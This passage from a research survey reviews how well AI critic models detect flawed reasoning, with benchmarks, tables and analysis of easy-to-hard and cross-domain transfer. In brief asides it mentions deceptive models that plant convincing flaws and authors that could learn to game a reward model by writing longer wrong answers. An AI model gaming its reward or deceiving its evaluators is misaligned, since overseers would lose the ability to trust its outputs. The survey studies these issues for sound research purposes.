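| Modified TheoremQA | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 87.4% | 90.5% (substitute) |
| Python650, arguments | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
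| CELS Law | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS Surgery | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The leading models had similar verdict scores on the medicine, science and theorem sets but differed more in how well they explained what was wrong. On GPQA Diamond Plus, for example, GPT-4o scored about as well on verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the error.

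The two substitute figures come from OpenAI's o3 rather than from people. The researchers showed o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Even with that help, its description matched the reference for only 78.5% of the GPQA solutions. Some of the gap between the best model's 69.1% and a perfect score therefore probably comes from disagreement about which error comes first, or from grading mistakes. The gap of about nine points between 69.1% and 78.5% suggests that models also missed errors they could have recognized if shown the correct solution.

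The medical comparison overstates how well models do against experts, because the expert was one clinician working alone, while the reference labels came from several. Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better. CELS Law has only 40 solutions, so its scores are very uncertain.

In the preprint, every model scored well below the experts on Lojban. The later version added o3, released in April 2025, which roughly matched the experts on both tasks, while the other models stayed significantly below them. Since one new model closed the gap, the table is best read as a record of 2025. Models released since then are considerably stronger.

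A model also did the grading. The published version names it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the preprint was also inconsistent. Both models were among those tested, so in either case the grader scored its own answers. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the grader might favor some ways of describing an error over others.

How strictly a grader matches descriptions of flaws can change the score a lot. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in designs for machine learning experiments, requires an exact match on three points: which part of the design changed, how it changed, and why the change causes a problem. Suppose the planted flaw is that researchers chose their model using the test data. A critique that the test set is too small identifies the right part of the design but doesn't count as a match. The instructions also have the grader check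 whether a critic that missed the planted flaw found a different, valid one, which matters because a real research design can have problems that nobody planted.

### Right conclusions reached by faulty reasoning

The hardest test in the collection uses the flawed Python650 arguments that reach the right verdict, like the one about the empty list. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of them, compared with 76.8% of the flawed arguments that reach the wrong verdict. A second programmer's description of the problem matched the reference for 26.4% of the right-verdict arguments, compared with 59.6% of the wrong-verdict ones.

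When Recchia and colleagues read the failures, they found that models and annotators had both often missed subtle errors in these arguments. Errors are harder to notice when the conclusion is right, because the reader has no wrong answer to suggest that the reasoning failed. But 26.4% agreement also means that the reference is an unreliable standard. If an argument has two problems and the programmer wrote down one, a critic that reports the other gets no credit. The model could therefore have found a real problem in well over 40% of the arguments.

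The published interval for the 40.1% figure, 74 to 87%, is the one for the medical dataset, apparently copied by mistake. With 294 arguments, sampling error alone would be about six points either way.

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps become more common as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. Among solutions with right final answers, its annotators found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH competition set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Researchers who label every solution with a right answer as sound would therefore mislabel few solutions to easy problems but about half of those to the hardest.

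Those solutions came from models of 2024, and the rate depends on the author as well as the problem. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, 24 of the 154 solutions with the right final answer (16%) contained a reasoning error. In *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering test, an automatic check flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of five leading models' correct answers, though models that showed more arithmetic had more chances to slip. The check cannot detect when an answer misstates a rule and then calculates the right number, so finding those errors requires a reader.

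Yeadon and colleagues used their 24 cases to test whether giving a critic the reference answer makes it better at checking reasoning. Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the much more capable Fable 5, read each solution with and without the reference answer. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that the answer was known to be correct and warned them that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

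With the answer key, the critics' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they accepted, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But they caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3.

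In a second experiment, the researchers left the solutions alone and changed the supposedly correct answer, using seven of the eight models:

- When the prompt endorsed a flawed solution's own wrong answer, the critics flagged that solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. They also flagged it 39 points less often than when they had no answer at all.
- When the prompt contradicted a sound solution by giving a wrong answer as correct, the critics flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they said the error was in one of the steps before the conclusion.

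So a critic that relies on a wrong answer key will often invent a flaw to explain the mismatch. This matters for training data because several methods show a model the reference answer while it labels or critiques solutions. Tang and colleagues' SCRIT used complete reference solutions, which give the model more to check against, but a wrong one could cause the same problem. *FAPO* (2025), a training method that tries to detect right answers with faulty reasoning, also includes the reference answer in its prompts. The physics results suggest that the reference answer may add little in such cases. But those results come from only 24 examples, and the lead author adjudicated the labels for 16 of them, so they justify testing the prompts but not yet abandoning them.

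### What each source of errors teaches a critic

A critic will usually have to find natural errors, and training on large human-labeled collections of them produces good critics in mathematics. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) compares process reward models on ProcessBench. One trained on 264,000 human-annotated examples performed strongly, and another trained on 1.8 million examples did better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on pseudo-labels in place of human annotations scored very low on the same test.

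Labeling 264,000 medical answers at 29 minutes each would take about 128,000 hours, or 64 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have few natural errors to train on in the subjects where they most need them. The errors they do have are biased toward those that annotators notice. To find enough errors, researchers also look for questions that models get wrong, so 160 of the 222 usable medical answers are flawed. A critic trained on that mixture might learn to expect errors in most medical answers.

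Inserted errors are easier to produce in large numbers than expert-labeled ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert 713 errors into papers from the machine learning conference ICML. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) used rules to generate 20,000 training examples with errors in logical reasoning. A critic can then train on many examples of error types that might appear only a few times in an expert-labeled set.

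But the critic also learns whatever the inserter tends to do. Because of how the templates worked, the rules for the logic examples produced some errors, such as confusing "and" with "or", far more often than others. The researchers reduced the most frequent types and kept rarer ones such as circular reasoning. The final mixture was more balanced, but it still reflected the templates and the researchers' choices rather than a count of the mistakes models make. A critic trained on it might look hardest for errors that current models seldom make. CriticGPT picked up a similar bias from the bugs its contractors inserted.

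Inserters also find it easier to write something wrong than to leave out something important. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on descriptions of studies that try to measure a policy's effects. Of the 33 altered descriptions, 22 state a bad design choice and 11 omit something the study needed. Running on GPT-4o, the reviewer caught 19 or 20 of the stated flaws but only 5 of the omissions. The test used a prompted system, but it suggests that a critic trained only on rewritten sentences would miss omissions, because it would get no practice at noticing them.

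The same study checked that its rewrites avoided phrases a keyword detector would flag, to guard against one obvious giveaway. It also ran the reviewer on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every stated flaw and the small Llama 3.1 8B caught 95%, but the models' false alarm rates on unaltered descriptions differed widely.

More variety in the inserted errors seems to help. *SynClaimEval* (2025) trained models to check claims against long documents. Training on several types of false claim worked better than training only on claims that couldn't be confirmed from the document, in all but one combination of model and test. But variety wasn't enough for Wu and colleagues. Their program for inserting errors often gave a high probability to the exact errors a model made naturally, yet training on its output still didn't teach models to catch those errors reliably.

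In deceptive solutions like those in GPQA Diamond Plus, someone has tried to make the false step look right, unlike in honest mistakes or careless insertions. A critic trained on many of them might learn to check the steps that seem most convincing. However, these solutions reflect what a specialist thinks will fool a reader. Recchia and colleagues warn that experts' flaws may not resemble those that deceptive models, or models trained in debate, would write. A fixed set of solutions also can't adapt once critics learn its tricks, and each new example needs a specialist.

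A critic that has learned the habits of whoever inserted the errors should do worse on errors from another source, but FindTheFlaws can't be used to test this cleanly because its errors from different sources are also in different subjects. A critic that did well on the sharpened science solutions and badly on the natural medical errors might have learned the specialists' habits, or it might just not know enough medicine.

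## From easier to harder problems within one subject

To test whether a critic's skill carries over to harder problems, researchers need to keep the subject and the source of the errors the same and change only the difficulty. They also need to know how much improvement to expect, because even a critic trained on hard problems will miss some errors in them.

### A measure of transfer

One measure divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training:

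transfer = (E − U) / (H − U),

where U is the model's score without training, E its score after training on easy problems, and H its score after training on hard ones. All three scores come from the same hard test problems.

Suppose a model scores 40% untrained, 54% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training added 14 points and hard training added 20, so transfer is 14/20, or 70%. A value of 100% means easy training worked as well as hard training, and 0% means it didn't help.

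The transfer figure depends heavily on how good the hard training was. If mislabeled examples had limited the hard-trained model to 55%, transfer would be 14/15, or 93%. If that model had reached only 50%, transfer would be 140%, even though the easy-trained model scores 54% in every case. A bad prompt for the untrained model also inflates the figure. If it lowered the untrained model's score from 40% to 20%, transfer would rise from 70% to 85%.

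### Answering hard questions after easy training

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used this ratio and called it Supervision Gap Recovered. They tested how well models answered questions, not how well models criticized answers. Their main model was Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

| Test set | Questions | Easy | Hard |
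|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Science, math and computing | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia | Combine 1–2 facts | Combine 4–5 facts |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

In the main experiment, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Transfer was between 70% and 100% on all four sets. When the researchers fine-tuned the model instead, transfer stayed in that range on three of the sets but appeared lower on GSM8K.

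Transfer also fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. Training on eighth-grade science examples gave 74% transfer to college-level questions, while training on third-grade examples gave 57%.

Training on easy questions can even be the better choice in practice. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. For the same labeling budget, training on easy questions then usually gave better results on hard ones. It also did better on the MMLU questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

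*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar dependence on reward quality, although "easy" there refers to how easily a final answer can be checked. When rewards came from rules or a reference-based verifier, training on easy-to-check problems worked better than training on hard-to-check ones (39.6 against 35.7). When a language model was the grader, hard-to-check problems worked better (43.4 against 41.2). So training on easy problems can work better because the labels for the hard problems are bad, even if the model doesn't generalize unusually well.

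Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which is the more hopeful of the two hypotheses about transfer. Ten school science questions probably couldn't teach a model college physics. But the models trained on hard questions also saw very little data. Fine-tuning used only 160 questions, because the researchers needed to keep enough hard ones for testing. Thousands of hard questions might have taught the model something new, which would raise H and lower the measured transfer. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in their initial training.

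### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing critics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained evaluators, which score solutions without explaining what is wrong with them. They used competition problems from MATH, which has five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

The evaluators started from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Some learned to judge each step from the human labels in PRM800K, some learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and some learned both. The researchers then used them to choose answers by weighted voting:

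1. The author model writes many solutions to a problem.
2. The evaluator estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to get a score for the solution.
3. The scores of all solutions with the same final answer are added together.
4. The answer with the highest total wins.

Evaluators trained on easy problems chose better answers than a majority vote, and their advantage was larger on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B system scored 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels. A majority vote over 256 solutions from 34B models trained on easy problems scored 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. Some of the difference could come from the larger number of solutions.

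The researchers also used the evaluators as rewards to train 7B author models. The best scored 34.0% overall, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels, but most of the improvement was on easy problems.

| Source of training data | Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Imitation only | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | After reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |
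| MetaMath | Imitation only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The overall scores imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the gains on hard problems amount to about seven more right answers in the first case and three in the second. The voting results are better evidence of transfer.

In another experiment, an evaluator trained on introductory programming problems picked one of 16 programs written by a 34B model for each harder problem. On interview-level problems, its choice passed all the tests 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a single attempt. A perfect chooser would have reached 18.3%, so the evaluator found a working program for about 58% of the problems that had one. On 100 competition problems, its choice worked for three, compared with an average of two for a single attempt.

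The voting experiments compare evaluators with majority voting, not with evaluators trained on hard problems, so they don't measure how much skill transfers from easy problems to hard ones. Sun and colleagues chose not to measure transfer as a ratio because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on all difficulty levels.

One of their experiments shows how misleading the ratio could be. They trained a 7B model to write solutions by imitating those in PRM800K, then tested it on hard problems. It scored 12.2% after training on easy problems, 13.0% after training on hard ones and 9.9% after training on all levels. If the untrained model had scored 5%, transfer would be 90% using the score from hard-problem training as H, but 147% using the score from training on all levels. The highest and lowest of the three scores differ by only about eight solved problems.

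### Locating errors in olympiad solutions

*ProcessBench*, released in December 2024, reported less encouraging results. Models had to find the first wrong step in a single solution instead of choosing among several solutions. The scores below use the same version of F1 as DeepCritic's.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, trained on automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
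| Skywork-PRM-7B, trained to score steps | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Same 7B model, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The last two columns cover olympiad-level problems. The researchers concluded that existing process reward models typically failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. Skywork's score, for example, fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to about 22 on olympiad ones.

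Part of that fall may come from how the researchers converted Skywork's scores into verdicts. Skywork gives each step a number, and steps below a cutoff count as wrong. The researchers picked the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K and used it for all four sets. If Skywork generally scores steps in olympiad solutions lower or higher than steps in GSM8K solutions, that cutoff will work badly on them even if Skywork still scores right steps above wrong ones.

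The model trained on PRM800K generalized much better to harder problems. PRM800K contains human labels for solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers removed any problems that were also in the test. The trained model scored 36.9 points higher than the prompted baseline on MATH, and 36.5 and 31.6 points higher on the two harder olympiad sets, although its own score was lower on those sets than on MATH.

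This result doesn't show how much skill transferred either, because nobody trained the same model on olympiad solutions for comparison. With prompting alone, the 7B model was also a very poor critic, so training may have taught it how to do the task as well as how to recognize errors. Without critic training, GPT-4o did about as well as the trained 7B model on OlympiadBench and better on Omni-MATH, and o1-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, did far better on both.

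The source of the labels seems to explain much of the difference between the trained models. Math-Shepherd's labels, like DeepCritic's automatic ones, came from repeated completions. Such labels are less reliable on hard problems, where wrong steps more often lead to right answers. Step labels still mattered in 2026, when the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat an ordinary step-supervised model by 9.2% but did worse overall than a model with far more step labels.

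### Why an evaluator can choose well and still miss the error

The results on voting and on locating errors are compatible because the two tasks need different skills. Suppose an author writes ten solutions to a hard problem. Six give the answer 12, which is wrong, and four give 15, which is right. The evaluator gives the wrong solutions an average score of 0.20 and the right ones 0.35. The scores add up to 1.2 for 12 and 1.4 for 15, so weighted voting picks 15, while a majority vote would have picked 12.

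But if any score below 0.5 means "flawed", the same evaluator has rejected all ten solutions, including the four correct ones. It may also have given its lowest scores to steps that contain no error. Weighted voting only requires the evaluator to score correct solutions slightly higher on average, and its mistakes about individual solutions can cancel out. Someone reading a single proof can't average out those mistakes and needs to know which step to check.

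Voting also gives an evaluator full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, while *ProcessBench* gives credit for locating the error in that solution.

The studies also differ in difficulty and in labels. MATH levels 4 and 5 are easier than most olympiad problems. Sun and colleagues' main evaluators learned from human labels, as did the model that held up best on ProcessBench. An evaluator trained on easy problems may therefore be good enough to help train an author but not to help a judge.

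A slight preference for right solutions may not be enough even for training an author. *VeriGate* (2026) found that wrong answers a process reward model had scored highly were generally longer than other wrong answers, in both words and steps. An author rewarded by such a model could learn to write longer wrong answers.

### Recent competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on harder material, using 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. In 78.5% of cases, the problem was open-ended, so a critic couldn't just compare final answers.

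The labeling took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification.

The evaluation covered 29 models and used the same version of F1 as ProcessBench. The last column gives each model's score on ProcessBench, an earlier test, where available.

| Critic | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Locating the first error | First error on *ProcessBench* |
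|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 58.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that was among the best on ProcessBench, lost more than half its score. It still beat the prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 21 points, compared with 17 on ProcessBench, so its advantage from training may have carried over even though it missed most of the errors. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models had different starting points.

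The weaker critics failed mainly by approving almost everything. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out one of the cases.

The critics that scored below 50 at locating errors were poor, but most were probably better than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe several of these scores as worse than random guessing because they treat 50 as the score for chance. Solutions had about nine steps on average, so a critic naming steps at random would find the first error far less than half the time.

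Some models improved without any training. GPT-5's score for locating errors rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it judged every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. With the same method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Allowing more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6, while a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Researchers studying transfer need to give their prompted baseline this kind of help, or they may credit training with gains that a better prompt would have produced.

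Varying the prompt may work better than repeating it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that combining verdicts from several different prompts helped models grade olympiad proofs. In the same study, most models' accuracy changed when proofs that earned six out of seven points counted as correct along with perfect ones.

Hard2Verify's scores date from October 2025 and probably understate what the best critics can do now. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the test with GPT-5.4-mini. Other 2026 studies, including *AdvancedMathBench*, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and *QEDBENCH*, also examine how well models judge proofs. But a high score on any of these tests wouldn't establish easy-to-hard transfer unless the critic's training had left out hard problems. DeepSeekMath-V2's success on olympiad problems doesn't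 establish it either, because its critic learned from experts' scores of proofs and not from easy problems alone.

### Hard for the author, the critic or the judge

These studies sort problems by school grade, competition level or number of steps, and how hard a problem seems may depend on the measure used. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert ratings, question length, and how hard the question was for smaller models to learn. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. A high transfer value under one measure therefore might not hold under another.

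The problems that are hard for a model to solve can differ from those that are hard for people. *VeriGate* collected 280 grade-school problems on which every sampled attempt by a 1.5B model had failed. *QEDBENCH* found that leading models did almost perfectly on university mathematics that could be solved by a standard method, such as applying the residue theorem, but struggled with proofs that required searching for a specific object. Those proofs could be easier for a critic to check than for a model to write, since checking that an object meets its requirements is often simpler than finding it.

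*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows formally that a model can learn to verify solutions without learning to generate them. One of its test tasks is checking Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route can take a very long search, but checking one only requires following it.

Pandit and colleagues tried to measure this difference for proofs by comparing the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share it judged accurately when checking its own work. The second figure was usually higher, which they took as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. If six of a proof's ten steps are right, a critic that approves everything also judges six of the ten accurately. To score higher, it only has to catch a few errors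 while raising fewer false alarms. The better critics in the study also tended to be better at solving hard problems.

How hard it is for a critic to find errors also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude's errors most easily. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself.

People can find it hard to judge a solution even when they don't have to produce one. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated over olympiad solutions when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. Even with reference solutions to help, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 66.7% of the flawed grade-school ones. ProcessBench dropped about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed, so the hardest cases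 to judge are probably missing from the test. The labels on the remaining solutions may be less reliable for olympiad problems.

Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, its solutions were written by more capable models, and its answers are proofs. A critic's lower score on Hard2Verify could come from any of these differences. Researchers could separate the effects of the first two by having strong and weak models each solve both easy and hard problems, then training critics on one of the four combinations and testing them on the other three.

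## From one subject to another, and from test problems to real work

Labels are easy to get in mathematics and programming but scarce in law, medicine and policy. Training models to find flaws in mathematics would be useful for subjects where labels are scarce if the skill carried over.

When a critic trained on algebra is tested on contract law, the types of error probably change along with the subject. For example, the critic may have to find an overlooked exception instead of a step that doesn't follow. The arguments may also come from a different model, which writes differently and makes different mistakes. In real work, even the standard for success can change, because people may not want to keep a program that passes its tests. Many studies change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in the critic's score.

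Two results described earlier are weak evidence of cross-domain transfer. CriticGPT found real problems in answers that were mostly not code, but the experiment had no prompted baseline. The "out-of-domain" gain in Critique-RL was on other mathematics problems.

### Mathematics-trained evaluators on law, biology and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-trained process reward models in 14 subjects, using about 150 college-level multiple-choice questions per subject from MMLU-Pro. A small Llama model wrote the solutions, and the process reward models chose answers by weighted voting. The table shows how many percentage points weighted voting added compared with a simple majority vote over 16 solutions.

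| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so the gains in the last four subjects amount to two questions at most. This could mean that these models can't judge legal reasoning, or that there was little to gain, for example because the author model seldom reached the right answer in any of its attempts. Training a critic on law would help distinguish these explanations.

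Zeng and colleagues trained a model on all 14 subjects. They collected 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions and had a larger Llama model, which could see the reference answer, mark the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "sound" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. When the model had neither the reference answer nor a set of definitions, agreement on the sound solutions fell to 7%. The labels are inexpensive to produce, but they are noisy and still depend on an answer key.

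In law, the resulting model gained 7.9% over a majority vote, while Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.3%. Better evaluation could therefore improve the legal answers, and mathematics training gave about a sixth of the gain from training on all subjects. But the two models also had different base models, and the one used for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM specializes in mathematics and may know little law. Zeng and colleagues found that a mathematics-specialized Qwen model was a worse starting point than Llama even for training on all subjects.

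Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took a Llama model already trained on the step labels in PRM800K and trained two copies of it further, one on only the mathematics questions from their new data and the other on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The copy trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics, as expected. It also did slightly better in mathematics, perhaps because the starting model had already learned most of what it could from such problems.

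They also tried skipping PRM800K and training an ordinary Llama model directly on all 14 subjects. The resulting model was worse at mathematics but about as good at everything else, so the earlier mathematics training added little in the other subjects once the model had examples from them.

Adding 73,829 inserted errors of five types, including false assumptions and contradictions between steps, didn't significantly improve the model either. A wider range of inserted errors therefore did not substitute for solutions from more subjects.

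An evaluator that writes out its reasoning before giving a score may need fewer examples from other subjects than one that outputs only a score. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares the two kinds. The researchers trained each kind on a single MMLU-Pro subject, tested it on that subject, and compared it with a version trained on all subjects. The score-only evaluators did much worse when trained on one subject than on all of them, while the reasoning evaluators lost little and sometimes improved. The multi-subject versions also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that variety alone made the difference. But it fits the more hopeful hypothesis about transfer, that a model that writes critiques can use what it already knows.

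Some errors seem to occur in many subjects. *CritICL* (2026) describes a method that adds critiques of earlier failures to the model's prompt, without retraining the model. On mathematics problems, the average score was 59.7 with critiques of mathematics failures and 58.4 with critiques of failures on graduate-level science questions. The researchers suggest that skipped steps and missing constraints occur in both subjects, while misapplied formulas and confused concepts are specific to one.

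### Why a gain in a new subject doesn't measure transfer

As with harder problems, measuring transfer to a new subject requires comparison with a critic trained on that subject. Suppose training on algebra raises a critic's score on contract-law arguments from 50% to 58%. Transfer is 80% if training on contract law would have raised the score to 60%, but only 23% if it would have raised it to 85%.

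The 8-point gain might also have nothing to do with finding flaws. Training can teach a critic to follow the answer format, or to object more often on a test where most arguments are flawed. Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, checked for this on a task where models name which of nine types of fallacy appears in an argument that misuses health research. They had a model write new examples in the style of the benchmark's development set and fine-tuned other models on them. They then repeated the training with the text of the examples replaced by meaningless filler and the labels kept. Training on the original examples raised one model's macro-F1 from 0.550 to 0.622, while the same number of filler examples lowered it to 0.512, so the gain came from the content of the examples.

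Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.334 to 0.711 with more training examples and a better model to write them. The training and test examples come from the same benchmark, so this is an in-domain score and doesn't show cross-domain transfer. A transfer study needs such a score for comparison. For example, a critic trained on fallacies in political debates could be evaluated on the same test. But every argument in the test contains a fallacy, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

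### Logic games and misinformation

*LogicJitter*, an anonymous submission on the peer-review site OpenReview, proposes training models to find flaws in logic games to make them better at detecting misinformation. A program generates the games and their errors, so nobody has to label anything. The games cover arithmetic, cause-and-effect networks, formal grammars and descriptions of scenes.

In one example, the program evaluates 7x³ at x = 7 and claims that 7 × 343 is 770. A character called "a quaint crew" approves, and the model has to say whether the crew is right. The program then corrects the working to 2,401 but gives the final answer as 2,365. The crew objects, and the model should agree with the crew. Characters have random descriptions and are right or wrong at random, which is meant to teach the model to ignore who is speaking.

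The move from games to news changes the subject, the type of error and the author. A broken rule in a game is always visible in the text, while a false health claim may be logically consistent. The model also answers only "true" or "false", so the test doesn't show whether it can identify an error.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models on a mix of the games and training data from the target task. The table shows the results for GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on PubHealth (a set of health claims) and VitaminC (a set of claims based on Wikipedia edits).

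| Training data | PubHealth | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Target data and games without errors | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Target data and games with errors | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Target data and complete games, with characters and revisions | 66.2% | 59.7% |
| Games in place of all target data | 55.9% | 51.4% |

The researchers concluded that the games improve misinformation detection. Inserted errors seem to matter a lot on PubHealth. On VitaminC, though, games without any errors worked almost as well, so practice at finding flaws can't be the main reason the model improved there.

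The PubHealth baseline is also very weak. The journal version, by Herranz-Celotti and Viviani (2026), reports that 30.6% of PubHealth claims are true, so a model that always answered "false" would score about 69%, more than any model in the table. The best result with games, 79.9%, came from replacing half of the PubHealth data with them. But a model trained only on VitaminC's human-labeled claims scored 79.1% on PubHealth.

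Only the last row of the table tests transfer from games alone, and it provides little evidence. These models scored close to models trained on the target data, but mostly because the target training went badly. If an untrained GPT-2 scored 50% on PubHealth, a gain of only 5.9 points would count as 120% transfer. On ISOT, a collection of real and fake news articles, a Llama model trained on games scored 19.5%. About half of the articles are real, so a score that far below 50% means the model separated the two kinds fairly well but swapped the labels.

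Results also varied erratically with the amount of game data. On VitaminC, accuracy was 93.0% when the researchers added a quarter as much game data as target data, 65.5% with half as much and 59.7% with an equal amount. Swings this large suggest the outcome depends heavily on the particular training run. Several runs of each version and a control that mixes in text with no logic to learn would show whether the reasoning practice helps.

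### Valid arguments that sound like fallacies

A critic trained on everyday arguments can learn what a fallacy often sounds like and flag valid arguments that sound similar. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) found this problem in a detector trained on CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 news comments. The detector was DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text but doesn't write critiques. It flagged an argument that studies show exercise is good for the heart, and therefore the speaker should go to the gym more, which Singh attributes to the words "studies" and "therefore".

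To correct the habit, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of valid and fallacious arguments that were supposed to differ only in their logic. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The valid one concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. Because both use "so", the detector can't rely on that word to tell them apart.

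The test set contained 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the valid ones included phrases such as "experts say" that the detector might mistake for signs of a fallacy.

| Training data | F1 on news comments | False alarms on valid Reddit arguments | Fallacies caught on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments only | 86.2 | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| News comments and the pairs | – | 36.0% | 100.0% |
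| News comments and three copies of the pairs | 86.6 | 26.7% | 95.3% |

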